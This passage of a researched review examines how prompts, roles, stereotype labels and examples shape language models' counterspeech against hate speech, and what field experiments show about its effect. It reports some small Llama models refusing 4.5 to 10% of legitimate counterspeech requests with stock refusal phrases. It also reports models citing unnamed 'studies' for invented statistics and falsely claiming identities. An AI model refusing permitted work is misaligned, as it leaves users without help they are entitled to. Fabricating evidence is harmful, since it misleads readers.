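Giving a model a role determines even less about its reply. Ngueajio and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that gave the model the role of a professional at a non-governmental organisation who counters hate speech, and another that had the same professional write with compassion. Each of their three models answered 5,003 messages from Multitarget-CONAN and 2,000 tweets.

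Both roles made replies longer, even though the role prompts included an instruction to be concise and the plain prompt did not. On Multitarget-CONAN, Llama 3.1's replies averaged 52 words with the plain prompt, 106 with the professional role and 122 with the compassionate professional role. The dataset's own replies average 25 words. The compassionate replies were the longest but also the easiest to read.

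The roles also changed the tone. Another model labelled the main emotion in each reply. The plain prompt produced the widest range of emotions, and the professional role made replies more uniformly caring. The dataset's replies often expressed curiosity, which was not a main emotion in any model's replies to the same messages. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 asked far fewer questions than people did.

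Ngueajio and colleagues didn't count strategies, but their published example suggests that the argument barely changed between prompts. Three models each answered the message "Migrants steal our jobs" under three prompts. All nine replies said that migrants contribute to the economy or the community, and seven mentioned jobs that are hard to fill. Llama's compassionate version added that each job a migrant takes creates one or two more for locals, citing only unnamed "studies". The reply in the dataset argues instead that migrants can hardly steal jobs when the most they get is a short-term permit.

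One example is weak evidence, but a role such as "NGO professional" describes someone who might reasonably use any strategy, so there is no obvious reason for it to move a model away from its default. A more specific role, such as a former member of a hate group, might do so, but the replies would then include false claims of personal experience.

### Supplying details of the stereotype

The prompts in *Deconstructing Stereotypes* name no strategy but add information about the target. Native speakers of English, Spanish and Italian had labelled each hateful message for three things:

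- whether it states its stereotype or only implies it;
- the scope of the generalisation, which can be "universal" (everyone in the group), "majority" (most of them) or "essentialist" (part of their nature);
- the kind of trait involved, such as low intelligence, criminality or being an economic burden.

Native speakers rated Ministral's Spanish and Italian replies in the same way as its English ones. The table gives the average of all six ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 5, which cover grammar and politeness as well as argument. The last column shows how often raters chose each condition's reply as their favourite across all three languages.

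| Condition | Information in the prompt | English | Spanish | Italian | Favourite, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The message | 3.89 | 3.57 | 3.82 | 11 |
| B | The message and the implied stereotype | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.56 | 10 |
| C | The message and the labels | 4.53 | 4.43 | 4.21 | 71 |
| D | The message, the implied stereotype and the labels | 4.63 | 4.34 | 4.68 | 133 |

The implied stereotype alone was little or no help in any language, possibly because Ministral could already infer it. Adding the labels helped in every language. The same pattern held when models scored replies to the full set of 496 messages. Conditions C and D scored higher than A and B for all 11 combinations of language and model, by about half a point on average.

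The labels also made the models argue more directly with the message. An automatic test estimated the probability that each reply contradicted the hateful message. For Llama's English replies, the average was 0.15 with the message alone and 0.49 with everything in the prompt. We would expect this increase if the labels point to a weakness in the message, such as a "universal" claim that a single exception can disprove.

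However, the examples in the paper suggest two other reasons for the higher ratings, one of which is length. For example, a message complained that women object to discrimination at work even though the law now allows them to work. Ministral's English reply was about 55 words long in condition A and about four times as long in condition D. The study doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of length.

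The other is how the study rated facts. Human raters scored "factuality" by the number of specific facts in a reply, so an invented statistic could raise the score. The model judges were told to consider correctness too, but seem not to have done so strictly. In condition C, Ministral answered an insult against women who want abortions by citing unnamed studies in which over 90% of abortions in the United States involved women with no criminal history. The judges gave this reply an average factuality score of 4.33.

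The insult hadn't mentioned crime, but Ministral's reply defended women against that accusation, apparently because the trait was labelled "moral and criminal threat". Something similar happened with the message about discrimination, where the implied stereotype in the prompt was "women shouldn't work" and the trait was being an economic drain. In condition D, Ministral argued that women should work and that their employment helps the economy. The shorter reply from condition A mentioned unequal pay, missed promotions and harassment, which the women in the message were complaining about. It arguably answered the message better, but the judges scored it 4.44 overall and the condition D reply 4.94.

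### Choosing the strategy

All of these methods except the menu and the role require someone to make a decision about the post first. The user may have little to base that decision on. According to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, researchers still know little about which types of counterspeech work best in which conditions.

A reply can follow its instruction and still be bad if the strategy doesn't suit the post. In *CrowdCounter*, the models wrote replies of every type to the test posts, whether or not the type suited the post. One post consisted mostly of racist abuse and asked whether the person it addressed was from Houston. Llama 3, told to write a contradiction, replied that it is not a fact that Black people are from Houston. The post contained no argument to contradict, so the model denied a claim that wasn't there. A denunciation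 would have been better, even though it is the generic reply that strategy instructions are meant to avoid.

Users could ask the model to choose a strategy, but this brings back the problem that naming one was meant to solve. GPT-3, for instance, once picked Acknowledgment and then agreed with the comment it should have opposed. Lisker and colleagues' prompt told models that if a post contained hate speech, they should condemn it and ignore the conspiracy theory. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were moderately good at recognising the 17 hateful posts, and Mistral missed most of them. All three were weak at condemning the hatred, often ignoring it or answering in a friendly tone. Models that denounce too readily under a neutral prompt may therefore still fail to denounce when told to.

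A middle option is for the user to describe the post and let the model decide how to answer, as in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*. People seem able to describe posts consistently. The annotators agreed well on both the scope of a stereotype and the kind of trait, with scores between 0.76 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. But labelling each message takes time, and the experiment used only human labels. If a model supplied the labels, any misreading of the post would carry over into the reply.

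## How examples change the reply

Users can show the model example replies instead of describing the reply they want. Suppose a user who wants questions includes two replies to other posts in the prompt, "Which women do you know well?" and "How many of your neighbours have you asked?" Both are a single short question, with no greeting, sympathy for the poster or condemnation. The instruction "ask a question" specifies only that the reply should contain a question, so a model could follow it by writing four sentences of denunciation and a question at the end.

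Examples can therefore convey things that are tedious or hard to describe, such as tone, format and how much of a post's claim to concede. They are worse at conveying which of these matter. The user above may have wanted questions of any length or short replies of any kind, and the two examples fit either. One reason to combine examples with an instruction is that the instruction can specify which the user wants.

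### Learning from examples as inference

Models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) attribute this ability to the structure of the texts that models are trained on. A document usually keeps to one pattern. Short biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which pattern the document follows. It can use the same ability to continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" after a prompt that calls Albert Einstein German and Mahatma Gandhi Indian.

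In counterspeech, the pattern could be a strategy. If examples affect the reply only by changing which strategy the model uses, the formula for choosing a strategy and carrying it out becomes

P(reply | post, examples) = Σₛ P(s | post, examples) × P(reply | post, s)

and, by Bayes' rule, treating the examples as independent of the new post once the strategy is fixed,

P(s | post, examples) ∝ P(s | post) × P(examples | s)

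Suppose a model asks questions in 10% of its replies and follows its default in the other 90%. Suppose also that a writer who asks questions is five times as likely to write each example as one who follows the default. The odds of a question start at 1:9, and each example multiplies them by 5, so they are 5:9, 25:9 and 125:9 after one, two and three examples. The model then asks questions in about 36%, 74% and 93% of its replies. The table adds two strategies that are rarer without examples.

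| Share with no examples | One example | Two examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 74% | 93% |
| 3% | 13% | 44% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 56% |

The lower rows matter because preference tuning may reduce a strategy from 10% of replies to 3% or 1%, as in the earlier invented example of sharpening. A user would then need more examples to get the model to use that strategy again.

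The five-to-one ratio is too high for many real examples. A reply that denounces a post and then asks a question might favour questioning by only 1.5 to 1, and three such replies would raise the 10% to just 27%. Similarly, Xie and colleagues prove that a model settles on the right pattern as the number of examples grows without limit, provided that the pattern is distinct enough from the alternatives. Their proof also assumes that a mixture of hidden Markov models, a simplified statistical process, generated the training text.

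Experiments on real models support the general idea but not the exact numbers. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked open models to predict coin flips. All of them started with a bias towards heads, and telling base models that the coin was unfair hardly changed their predictions. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, did slightly better. Showing the models a sequence of flips worked much better than describing the coin. Three flips helped, but 100 did not remove the error completely. Bayes' rule matched the models' predictions best when it gave older flips less weight.

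Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested something closer to a default by giving the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 up to 128 examples of answers in a character it normally avoids, such as a psychopath. The model's answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off, as the formula predicts. But the evidence from the examples grew more slowly than their number. If it grew with the square root of the number of examples, for instance, the first row of the table would read 36%, 52% and 64%. *AutoElicit* (2024) also describes evidence that in-context learning breaks a rule that any strictly Bayesian learner would follow.

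Most people who generate counterspeech use instruction-tuned models, and this tuning may make examples less effective. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks where examples had to override the model's expectations, such as predicting one person's survey answers. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. It did not cause similar losses on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability. The researchers suggest that tuned models may start with expectations too strong for examples to shift, which would mean starting from a lower row in the table.

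### Which parts of an example matter

A counterspeech example pairs a post with a reply, much as a classification example pairs a text with a label. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that correct pairing mattered surprisingly little in classification and multiple-choice tasks, one of which was detecting hate speech. They gave 12 models, including GPT-3, 16 labelled examples each, and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance typically fell by no more than 5 percentage points. It often fell much further when they replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences (by 3 to 16 points) or the labels with random English words (by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label). The examples helped mainly by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

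This finding may not apply to counterspeech, because a reply contains much more information than a label. If it does apply, a model could learn from examples that replies are short, blunt and full of questions without learning when a question is appropriate. Researchers could test this by shuffling the example replies among the example posts. If the model's new replies hardly changed, it would be learning a style of reply from the examples but not how to fit a strategy to a post.

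Examples and instructions also seem to work partly through different components of a model. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) studied simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They identified the 20 attention heads (components that move information between words) that contributed most to the right answer for each kind of prompt. Only 4 to 7 of the 20 were the same for examples and instructions, depending on the model. Activating the patterns from both kinds of prompt together usually worked better than activating either one alone. In some models, though, doubling a single pattern worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from stronger activation.

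### From no examples to twenty

In *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models*, Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie (2026) gave models no examples, one random example or twenty, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They tested six models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters on hateful messages from Multitarget-CONAN and three related datasets. The table gives averages across the six models. Novelty measures how much a reply's wording differs from that of a human reply to the same message.

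| Examples | Diversity | Toxicity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.651 | 0.046 | 0.825 |
| One | 0.704 | 0.052 | 0.808 |
| Twenty | 0.748 | 0.075 | 0.804 |

Examples made the replies more varied on average, but the increase came from only three of the models. Diversity rose from 0.52 to 0.73 for the smaller Llama 3.2 model, from 0.51 to 0.74 for the larger one, and from 0.64 to 0.77 for Gemma 2. The three SmolLM models averaged 0.74 with no examples and 0.75 with twenty.

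Some of the Llama models' gain may have come from refusing less, since refusals resemble one another and so lower diversity. Across the experiment, the smaller Llama model refused 10.1% of requests and the larger one 4.5%, with stock phrases such as "I cannot generate harmful content". The other four models almost never refused. The paper does not break refusal rates down by the number of examples, but the Llama models may well have refused most often when they had none, because an example makes it clear that the user wants a reply to the hateful message.

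The experiment also doesn't cleanly test a default strategy, because the models were already told to write one to three sentences that were "clear, factual, and empathetic". The published prompt for the Llama models puts "Debunk the claim" before each message, which is close to naming a strategy. These instructions left less for the examples to change.

#### Why diversity does not show a change of strategy

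A model can vary its wording without varying its strategy. "This is sexist" and "What an ugly thing to say" both denounce, but a simple measure of word overlap would rate them as completely different because they share no words. The same measure would rate "Simone de Beauvoir was not shallow" and "Was Simone de Beauvoir shallow?" as nearly identical, although the first states a counterexample and the second asks a question. Measures that compare meaning have a similar problem. They can rate a denunciation of racism and a denunciation of sexism as different because their topics differ, even though the strategy is the same.

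Incoherent or irrelevant replies can also raise the diversity score, because they have little in common with other replies. The smallest SmolLM model had the highest diversity of the six, averaging 0.772 across all the settings, while the larger Llama model averaged 0.667. But when 54 people rated the replies that the models wrote with one example, they judged 13.7% of the small model's replies to be gibberish, another 18.1% to be irrelevant, and 36.7% to support the hateful message. They judged 81.1% of the larger Llama model's replies to be relevant and specific. Muhammad and colleagues also link the smallest models' high diversity to incoherence.

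The raters saw only replies written with one example, so their judgements can't show whether examples improved the replies. They also agreed with one another only weakly, with kappas of 0.23 for relevance and 0.19 for quality.

Every model's replies scored higher for toxicity with twenty examples than with none. The scores stayed low, and classifiers can count a quoted insult as a new one. But when the researchers trained the models on replies from the same datasets, toxicity rose further, to 0.098, and novelty fell to 0.780. We would expect both changes if the models were moving from their own polite default towards the blunter style of the human replies.

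### Replies to comments on the news

Lin and colleagues' study of news comments combines examples with named strategies and background information. They used two models to pick out 1,258 offensive comments from tweets about news articles. Human annotators confirmed 891 of these, and 853 had replies that counted as counterspeech. The comments appeared under 279 articles from 93 outlets, and about 70% of them supported the article.

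GPT-4's default replies were kinder than people's and longer, averaging 46.1 words against 19.4. When evaluators imagined having posted the offensive comment, 77.4% said GPT-4's reply would convince them more than the human one. These reactions were imagined, and GPT-4's replies may have seemed more convincing partly because they were longer.

The researchers then tested two changes to the prompt. One added the news article's title, and the other named a strategy and showed randomly chosen human replies, each labelled with its strategy. The table compares both with the plain prompt. Diversity measures differences in meaning, and the counterspeech score is a classifier's confidence that a reply is counterspeech.

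| Model | Diversity: plain | Diversity: title | Diversity: strategy and examples | Counterspeech: plain | Counterspeech: title | Counterspeech: strategy and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.658 | 0.665 | 0.791 | 0.869 | 0.882 | 0.531 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.578 | 0.608 | 0.756 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.716 |
| GPT-4 | 0.624 | 0.678 | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.762 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3 | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.605 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.584 |

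People's replies scored 0.90 for diversity, so the named strategies and examples closed a little over half of the gap between each GPT model and people. With the same additions, Llama 3's replies became slightly less varied. The article's title had a small effect on diversity, but according to another classifier, it also made the GPT models' arguments against the comment more direct.

GPT-3.5's counterspeech score fell from 0.869 to 0.740 when the prompt only named a strategy, and to 0.531 when the prompt also included five examples. Lin and colleagues don't discuss this fall, although they call five examples the best setting. Some of the replies may have stopped opposing the comment, but the classifier also seems to give certain strategies lower scores. In a further test that named strategies and gave the article's title, all three GPT models scored lowest when told to use hostile language,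 with GPT-3.5 at 0.249. Hostile language made up 16% of the strategies in the human replies, so a model that copied those replies well would score lower.

A comparison with the human replies supports this reading. GPT-3.5's score on a classifier of how argumentative a reply is fell from 0.280 with the plain prompt to 0.133 with a strategy and examples, compared with 0.14 for people's replies. Its toxicity score rose from 0.057 to 0.081, compared with 0.13 for people's. Both scores moved towards those of the people whose replies GPT-3.5 was shown. These people were arguing on Twitter, where replies are more often jibes than arguments, so the examples made GPT-3.5's replies more human but less argumentative. A user who wants reasoned counterexamples would need to choose examples that contain them.

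With a named strategy, three examples raised GPT-3.5's diversity to 0.782, and using five or ten instead changed it little. This resembles the invented case, in which three clear examples produce most of the change. But Lin and colleagues counted strategies only under the plain prompt, so their results do not show whether the examples changed the strategy or only the style.

Two of the replies selected as improvements suggest that the model can still reply generically when given both examples and background. One comment claimed that China and Ukraine owned Joe Biden's family and that Democrats were a threat to national security. The model expressed appreciation for the poster's "passion for politics" and added that "we are all Americans at the end of the day". This reply would fit under almost any partisan comment by an American. The comment was on an article about Jimmy Carter's modest house,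 so the article's title can't have helped the model much. The other reply, to a comment wishing death on people who refused a vaccine, mentions COVID-19 but mostly asks everyone to stick to facts and work together.

### Retrieving similar examples

Random examples may have little in common with the post being answered. For *ParsCN* (2026), a dataset of 1,100 pairs of hateful messages and replies in Persian, Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity chose examples to match each message. For the first 600 pairs, native speakers wrote replies to 450 messages, and translated and edited the other 150 pairs from English. For each of 500 new messages, a program then found the 10 most similar messages among the 600, and annotators picked the best of these pairs to put in the prompt. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 each wrote 125 replies, which the annotators checked and edited.

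Besides showing examples, the prompt limited replies to 50 words, defined six strategies and asked the model to mix two of them or pick the most effective one. Two experts rated the replies' effectiveness out of 5. The four models' averages ranged from 3.94 to 4.11, while replies by native speakers averaged 4.21 and translated replies 3.76. The evaluation did not test prompts with random examples or none, so it does not show what the matching contributed.

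The strategies in the finished dataset are familiar (replies could have several labels):

| Strategy | Replies | Share of the 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive response | 547 | 50% |
| Denouncing | 400 | 36% |
| Counter-questions | 323 | 29% |
| Facts | 221 | 20% |
| Warning of consequences | 185 | 17% |
| Contradiction | 168 | 15% |

These counts combine people's and models' replies, so they are not evidence of the models' defaults. The annotators followed guidelines that encouraged constructive replies, which helps to explain why positive responses were the most common. Denouncing came second, even though the annotators had tried not to rely on it too much. If models' replies are added to the dataset that supplies the examples, as they were here, later users may retrieve them too, and common strategies could become more common.

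Retrieval leaves the choice of strategy to whoever answered similar messages before, which helps if they chose well. But if they denounced most messages about Afghan immigrants, a new message on that subject will retrieve mostly denunciations.

### Copying, order and new defaults

A model may copy an example's content as well as its style. If a commenter mentions two close gay friends, a model that imitates the comment may claim to have gay friends, much as ChatGPT once began a reply with "I am a Muslim". Retrieval could make copying more likely, because the reply to a very similar post can often answer the new one with few changes. The novelty score that Muhammad and colleagues used would not reliably detect such copying, because it compares each reply with a human reply to the same message, not with the examples in the prompt.

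Results also depend on which examples a user picks. Muhammad and colleagues did not try different random examples in their one-example condition. The example in their published prompt answers the claim that women are too emotional to lead by arguing that understanding emotions is a strength in a leader, and it does not denounce anyone. An example consisting only of denunciation might have led to quite different replies.

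The order of the examples can also matter. According to *Order Matters* (2025), earlier research found that GPT-3's accuracy could change by tens of percentage points when only the order changed. *OptiSeq* (2025) gives a case in which only one of the six possible orders of three examples produced the right answer. The best order also differed between models and between test items, so a user can't find it once and reuse it. In *SMMILE* (2025), a test of models that answer medical questions about images, the position of the most relevant example affected the answers. Researchers disagree about whether order matters more than the choice of examples, and their evidence comes mostly from tasks with a right answer. In counterspeech, if the last example has the most influence and is always a denunciation, the replies may lean towards denouncing even when most of the examples use other strategies.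 Shuffling the examples for each new post would at least keep the same one from always coming last.

Even well-chosen examples can create a new default. In the invented case, three examples that ask questions raise the share of questions from 10% to 93%. If the user keeps the same three for every post, the model will ask nearly everyone questions, including people who post nothing but slurs. The user has chosen this strategy, but it is as much a default as denouncing nearly everyone.

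Mixing strategies in the examples may not solve this. If one example favours questioning by five to one and another favours the default by five to one, they cancel out, and the share of questions stays at 10%. But if both are short, the evidence for short replies adds up. A varied set of examples could therefore make replies shorter and blunter without changing their strategies. The examples might instead lead the model to vary its strategy, but the user can't count on that. Labelling each example with its strategy and naming the strategy to use for the new post avoids the problem, as in Lin and colleagues' prompts and Hassan and Alikhani's assigned condition.

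## Whether generic replies work worse on readers

Moving a model off its default is worthwhile only if another kind of reply works better on the people the user wants to reach. "Better" could mean that people judge the reply more convincing, or that it changes how the person who wrote the hateful post or bystanders behave afterwards. A reply can succeed at one of these and fail at another, since the people who rate replies are seldom the people who write hateful posts.

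"Generic" also has several meanings in this research. It can mean a reply that a model writes from the post alone, a fixed message that researchers send to everyone, or a reply that would fit under almost any post, such as a bare denunciation. The complaint about models' defaults concerns the third kind, which few experiments test directly.

### How convincing people judge a reply to be

Crowd workers in Mun and colleagues' study picked the most convincing of six short replies, and they picked denunciations least often. In a much larger experiment, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* tested whether replies improve when the model is given more than the comment it is answering. The researchers had a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answer 128 toxic comments from five Reddit forums about US politics, each under 36 set-ups. In the generic set-up,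 the model received only the comment. In others, it also received earlier messages from the thread or the commenter's past posts, or had been trained further on counterspeech or Reddit conversations.

Nearly 4,800 people then rated replies from the generic set-up and from six contextualised set-ups. They judged, among other things, how likely each reply was to make the commenter more civil. About half saw only the comment and the reply, and the rest also saw some of the context.

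Two of the six contextualised set-ups, both of which only added context to the prompt, matched or slightly beat the generic one. When the prompt included the thread and ten of the commenter's past posts, raters who saw no context found the replies significantly more adequate and more likely to persuade the commenter than generic replies. When the prompt included only the thread, only raters who saw the context found the replies significantly more likely to persuade the commenter.

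The other four set-ups, which all used further training, did worse than the generic one on relevance, adequacy, truthfulness and persuasiveness, although raters thought their replies sounded more human. Between 36% and 91% of their replies didn't appeal to any norm or ask the commenter to do anything, whereas every reply from the other three set-ups did at least one of these. Given the same thread and past posts, the model without further training always wrote a recognisable attempt at moderation, while one of the trained models failed to in 91% of cases, so context was not the cause.

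These ratings don't suggest that readers dislike formulaic replies. Raters preferred the replies from the model without further training, although those replies resembled one another more and 90% contained a stock moderation phrase. The replies that shared the most words with the comments they answered came from models with further training, and raters liked them less. But the preferred replies were also about three to six times as long, so raters may have been responding to length. The raters also agreed with one another very little.

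Angry replies were significantly less persuasive than others, though the experiment did not compare strategies. This is stronger evidence against harsh denunciations than against the mild ones that models usually write.

### What the author of the post does next

The raters were guessing how somebody else would react, whereas three field experiments on Twitter measured what people did after receiving a reply. Of the three, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing denouncing. In the winter of 2021–22, the researchers used accounts that looked like ordinary users' to reply to racist or xenophobic tweets, and tracked the 2,102 people in their final sample for four weeks.

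One group received a message of mild disapproval, such as "I understand you're angry, but you shouldn't use language like this." Three other groups received messages about the perspective of the people under attack. These messages asked the tweet's author to imagine reading it as one of those people, asked the author to remember being attacked online, or described how such tweets hurt a friend. A control group received no reply.

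| | No reply | Disapproval | Perspective messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Xenophobic share of later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Average likes on the tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Average retweets | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Perspective messages significantly increased deletions compared with no reply (p = 0.003), but disapproval messages did not (p = 0.31). Direct comparisons between the two were not significant, so these results do not establish that disapproval works worse. By a rough calculation from the percentages, the difference in deletions is 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 5. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take around 2,500 people per group, and the disapproval group had 377.

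The perspective messages were generic too. "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter" could be a reply to any hateful tweet, and it doesn't dispute the stereotype. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of generic reply and can't show whether a counterexample would work better than either.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021), tested three other kinds of message. In the winter of 2020–21, the researchers sent 1,350 people an appeal to empathy, a warning, a joke or nothing. The appeal to empathy told them, for example, that language like theirs hurts African Americans. The warning reminded them that friends and family could see the tweet, and the joke was a picture of an animal with a caption asking them to stop tweeting.

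The appeal to empathy made people 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet, and they sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. After correction for the number of tests, the p-values were 0.053 and 0.112, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. They also sent about 92 fewer tweets of any kind, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not fall significantly, so some may have tweeted less without changing their minds. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

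Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, added a language model to this kind of experiment. In June and July 2024, they replied to hateful posts by 2,664 people on X (formerly Twitter). Some people received one of five fixed messages that appealed to empathy or one of five that warned of consequences. Others received a reply that Llama 3 70B wrote for their post, using one of the same two strategies. A control group again received no reply.

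| | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Empathy, fixed | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Empathy, Llama 3 | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Warning, fixed | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Warning, Llama 3 | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

After adjusting for differences between people, Bär and colleagues found that the fixed warnings reduced later hateful posts by about one per person compared with no reply (p = 0.022). Llama 3's warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts than the fixed ones (p = 0.032), and its appeals to empathy led to more toxic language than the fixed appeals (p = 0.048). People who received Llama 3's appeals were also less likely to delete their posts than people who received no reply (p = 0.035).

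These are the four significant results from 18 main comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one, and none of the four would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The experiment is good evidence that tailoring replies to the post did not help much, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

Llama 3's replies also resembled the default that researchers complain about. The model was prompted to explain why each post was harmful, so it often denounced the post even when the assigned strategy was a warning. In reply to an obscenity about Islam, it called the post hate speech that could lead to violence against Muslims, and only then mentioned the poster's reputation. The fixed warnings mostly appealed to self-interest by mentioning job prospects and legal trouble. If the difference is real, it may come from this shift from self-interest to denunciation and have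 little to do with tailoring.

### What bystanders think and do

In Gennaro and colleagues' experiment, tweets that received a perspective message got fewer than half as many likes as tweets that received no reply. The difference was significant before correction for multiple tests (p = 0.04) but not after it (p = 0.08). Deleted tweets were counted as having no likes, but if they would otherwise have been about as popular as the rest, the extra deletions alone would have lowered the average only from 1.98 to about 1.9. The drop in likes after disapproval was smaller and not significant. Retweets were lowest after disapproval, but none of the differences in retweets were significant.

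*Echoes of Norms* asked 52 bystanders for their reactions. They were people in China aged 18 to 27 who opposed hate speech but seldom responded to it. Each read eight hateful posts on a mock-up of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, each followed by a GPT-5 reply from an account labelled as the platform's bot. Half of the replies gave reasons or facts, and the other half appealed to emotion by denouncing the post's author or supporting the people under attack.

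Participants rated the reasoned replies higher for quality and were more inclined to accept them (p < 0.001 for both). But the two kinds of reply did not differ in their effect on participants' confidence or willingness to respond to hate themselves (p = 0.45). The advantage in quality was clear when the tone was friendly but not significant when it was hostile. Because the emotional replies mixed denunciation with sympathy, we can't tell which of these participants disliked, though some found declarations of solidarity from a bot hollow.

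In interviews, some participants said a good reply encouraged them to join in, while others said it made them feel they no longer needed to. Poor replies discouraged some people and provoked others to write something better. This may be why hostile, emotional statements got some of the lowest ratings for quality but did relatively well on willingness to participate. The evidence is limited to 52 people reporting their intentions straight after reading, but it suggests that the most convincing reply may not be the one that gets the most bystanders to speak.

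Observational research gives more support to simple replies. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. Plain opinions without insults, even ones with no facts, were followed by the least hate, toxicity and extreme speech. This held for single exchanges, whole discussions and changes from day to day. In Hassan and Alikhani's scheme, a plain opinion is a Comment, one of the two relations that GPT-3 overused. The researchers matched similar cases, but matching can't rule out the possibility that people are more likely to offer plain opinions in discussions that are already calm.

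### The case for denouncing

Counterspeech can have purposes other than persuasion. In *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, the philosopher Maxime Lepoutre accepts that public hate speech attacks the dignity of its targets, but argues that counterspeech is a better way to block this harm than banning the speech. If the harm is a public message that some people are not equal members of society, an equally public rejection does some good whether or not it persuades the person who wrote the hate speech. A one-line reply such as "This is sexist, and women here deserve better" can do this.

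Denouncing also involves few factual claims, so a model has few chances to get a fact wrong. When Lisker and colleagues asked models to rebut conspiracy theories, about one reply in ten contained an invented or false claim. If a reply defends a minority with a false statistic, the hateful author can easily discredit it in front of the audience.

A third advantage of denouncing is that it doesn't treat a group's worth as debatable. Replying to "women are shallow" with a list of profound women may suggest that women would deserve less respect if the list were shorter. Someone who denounces the remark can refuse that debate, which some targets of abuse may prefer to having a stranger argue their case.

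The main objection to generic replies is that they leave the stereotype in place. A reader can accept that "women are shallow" is a rude thing to say and still think it is true. Participants in *Echoes of Norms* made a similar complaint, asking for replies that dealt with an author's reasoning "rather than just throwing back a generic line".

Arguing back has its own difficulty, because some changes to a conversation are easier to make than to undo. Lepoutre (2019) takes this point from the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan in *Can "More Speech" Counter Ignorant Speech?*. Once somebody has made women's shallowness the topic, even "women are not shallow" keeps readers thinking about women and shallowness together. Lepoutre proposes "positive" counterspeech, which asserts a truth incompatible with the falsehood without repeating it. For example, a reply could say "Simone de Beauvoir changed how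 philosophers think about freedom" instead of "Simone de Beauvoir was not shallow".

Critics have objected that drawing attention to a falsehood does not adequately explain why hate speech is so hard to correct, so positive counterspeech would not solve the problem. Lepoutre (2023) defends the proposal against these critics. If the proposal is right, it favours neither of the habits researchers found in models, because a correction often repeats the stereotype, and a bare denunciation can avoid repeating it but offers nothing to replace it.

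The argument from norms also depends on who is speaking, because a denunciation from a bot, unlike one from a neighbour, doesn't show that any neighbour objects. Readers who see the same sentence under every post may stop treating it as evidence of anything. Some participants in *Echoes of Norms* reacted this way. Others took the bot as a sign of the community's values and found it reassuring, perhaps because its label showed that the platform endorsed it.

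### Why the results differ

The results conflict most clearly on empathy. Compared with no reply, messages about the feelings of the people under attack raised the deletion rate by 8.4 percentage points in the first Twitter experiment and 3.6 in the second, but lowered it in the third, by 3.2 points with fixed messages and 3.4 with Llama 3 messages.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, between the second and third experiments. Bär and colleagues suggest that the platform had become more hostile by 2024, so people may have felt less pressure to take a post down. The fixed appeals had also changed. The earlier ones were short and usually named the group under attack, whereas the 2024 ones never named it and contained slogans such as "Let's choose to heal". But Llama 3's replies often named the group and did no better, so the slogans can't be the whole explanation.

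The 2024 sample also included different kinds of posts, such as one calling Joe Biden a Nazi. An appeal to consider a group's feelings makes little sense as a reply to that. Chance may also have contributed. The first experiment had only 259 people in its empathy group, and significant effects in studies that small tend to be overestimates.

The findings on context seem to conflict partly because "contextualised" has two meanings. Bär and colleagues use it for a reply that the model wrote for the particular post. In the 2026 Reddit study, such a reply is generic, and a contextualised one also draws on the thread, the community or the commenter's history. The two findings are compatible. People on Twitter responded no better to replies written for their post than to fixed messages, and raters slightly preferred replies that used more than the post. No one has tested replies that use more than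 the post on the people who wrote the posts.

Raters in the Reddit study accepted formulaic replies, while the Chinese participants complained about them. Readers' reactions may depend on whether the other replies they see are better or worse. In the Reddit study, the less formulaic replies were short and often missed the point. In *Echoes of Norms*, the formulaic reply competed with a fluent argument from a much stronger model.

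### When a default is a fault

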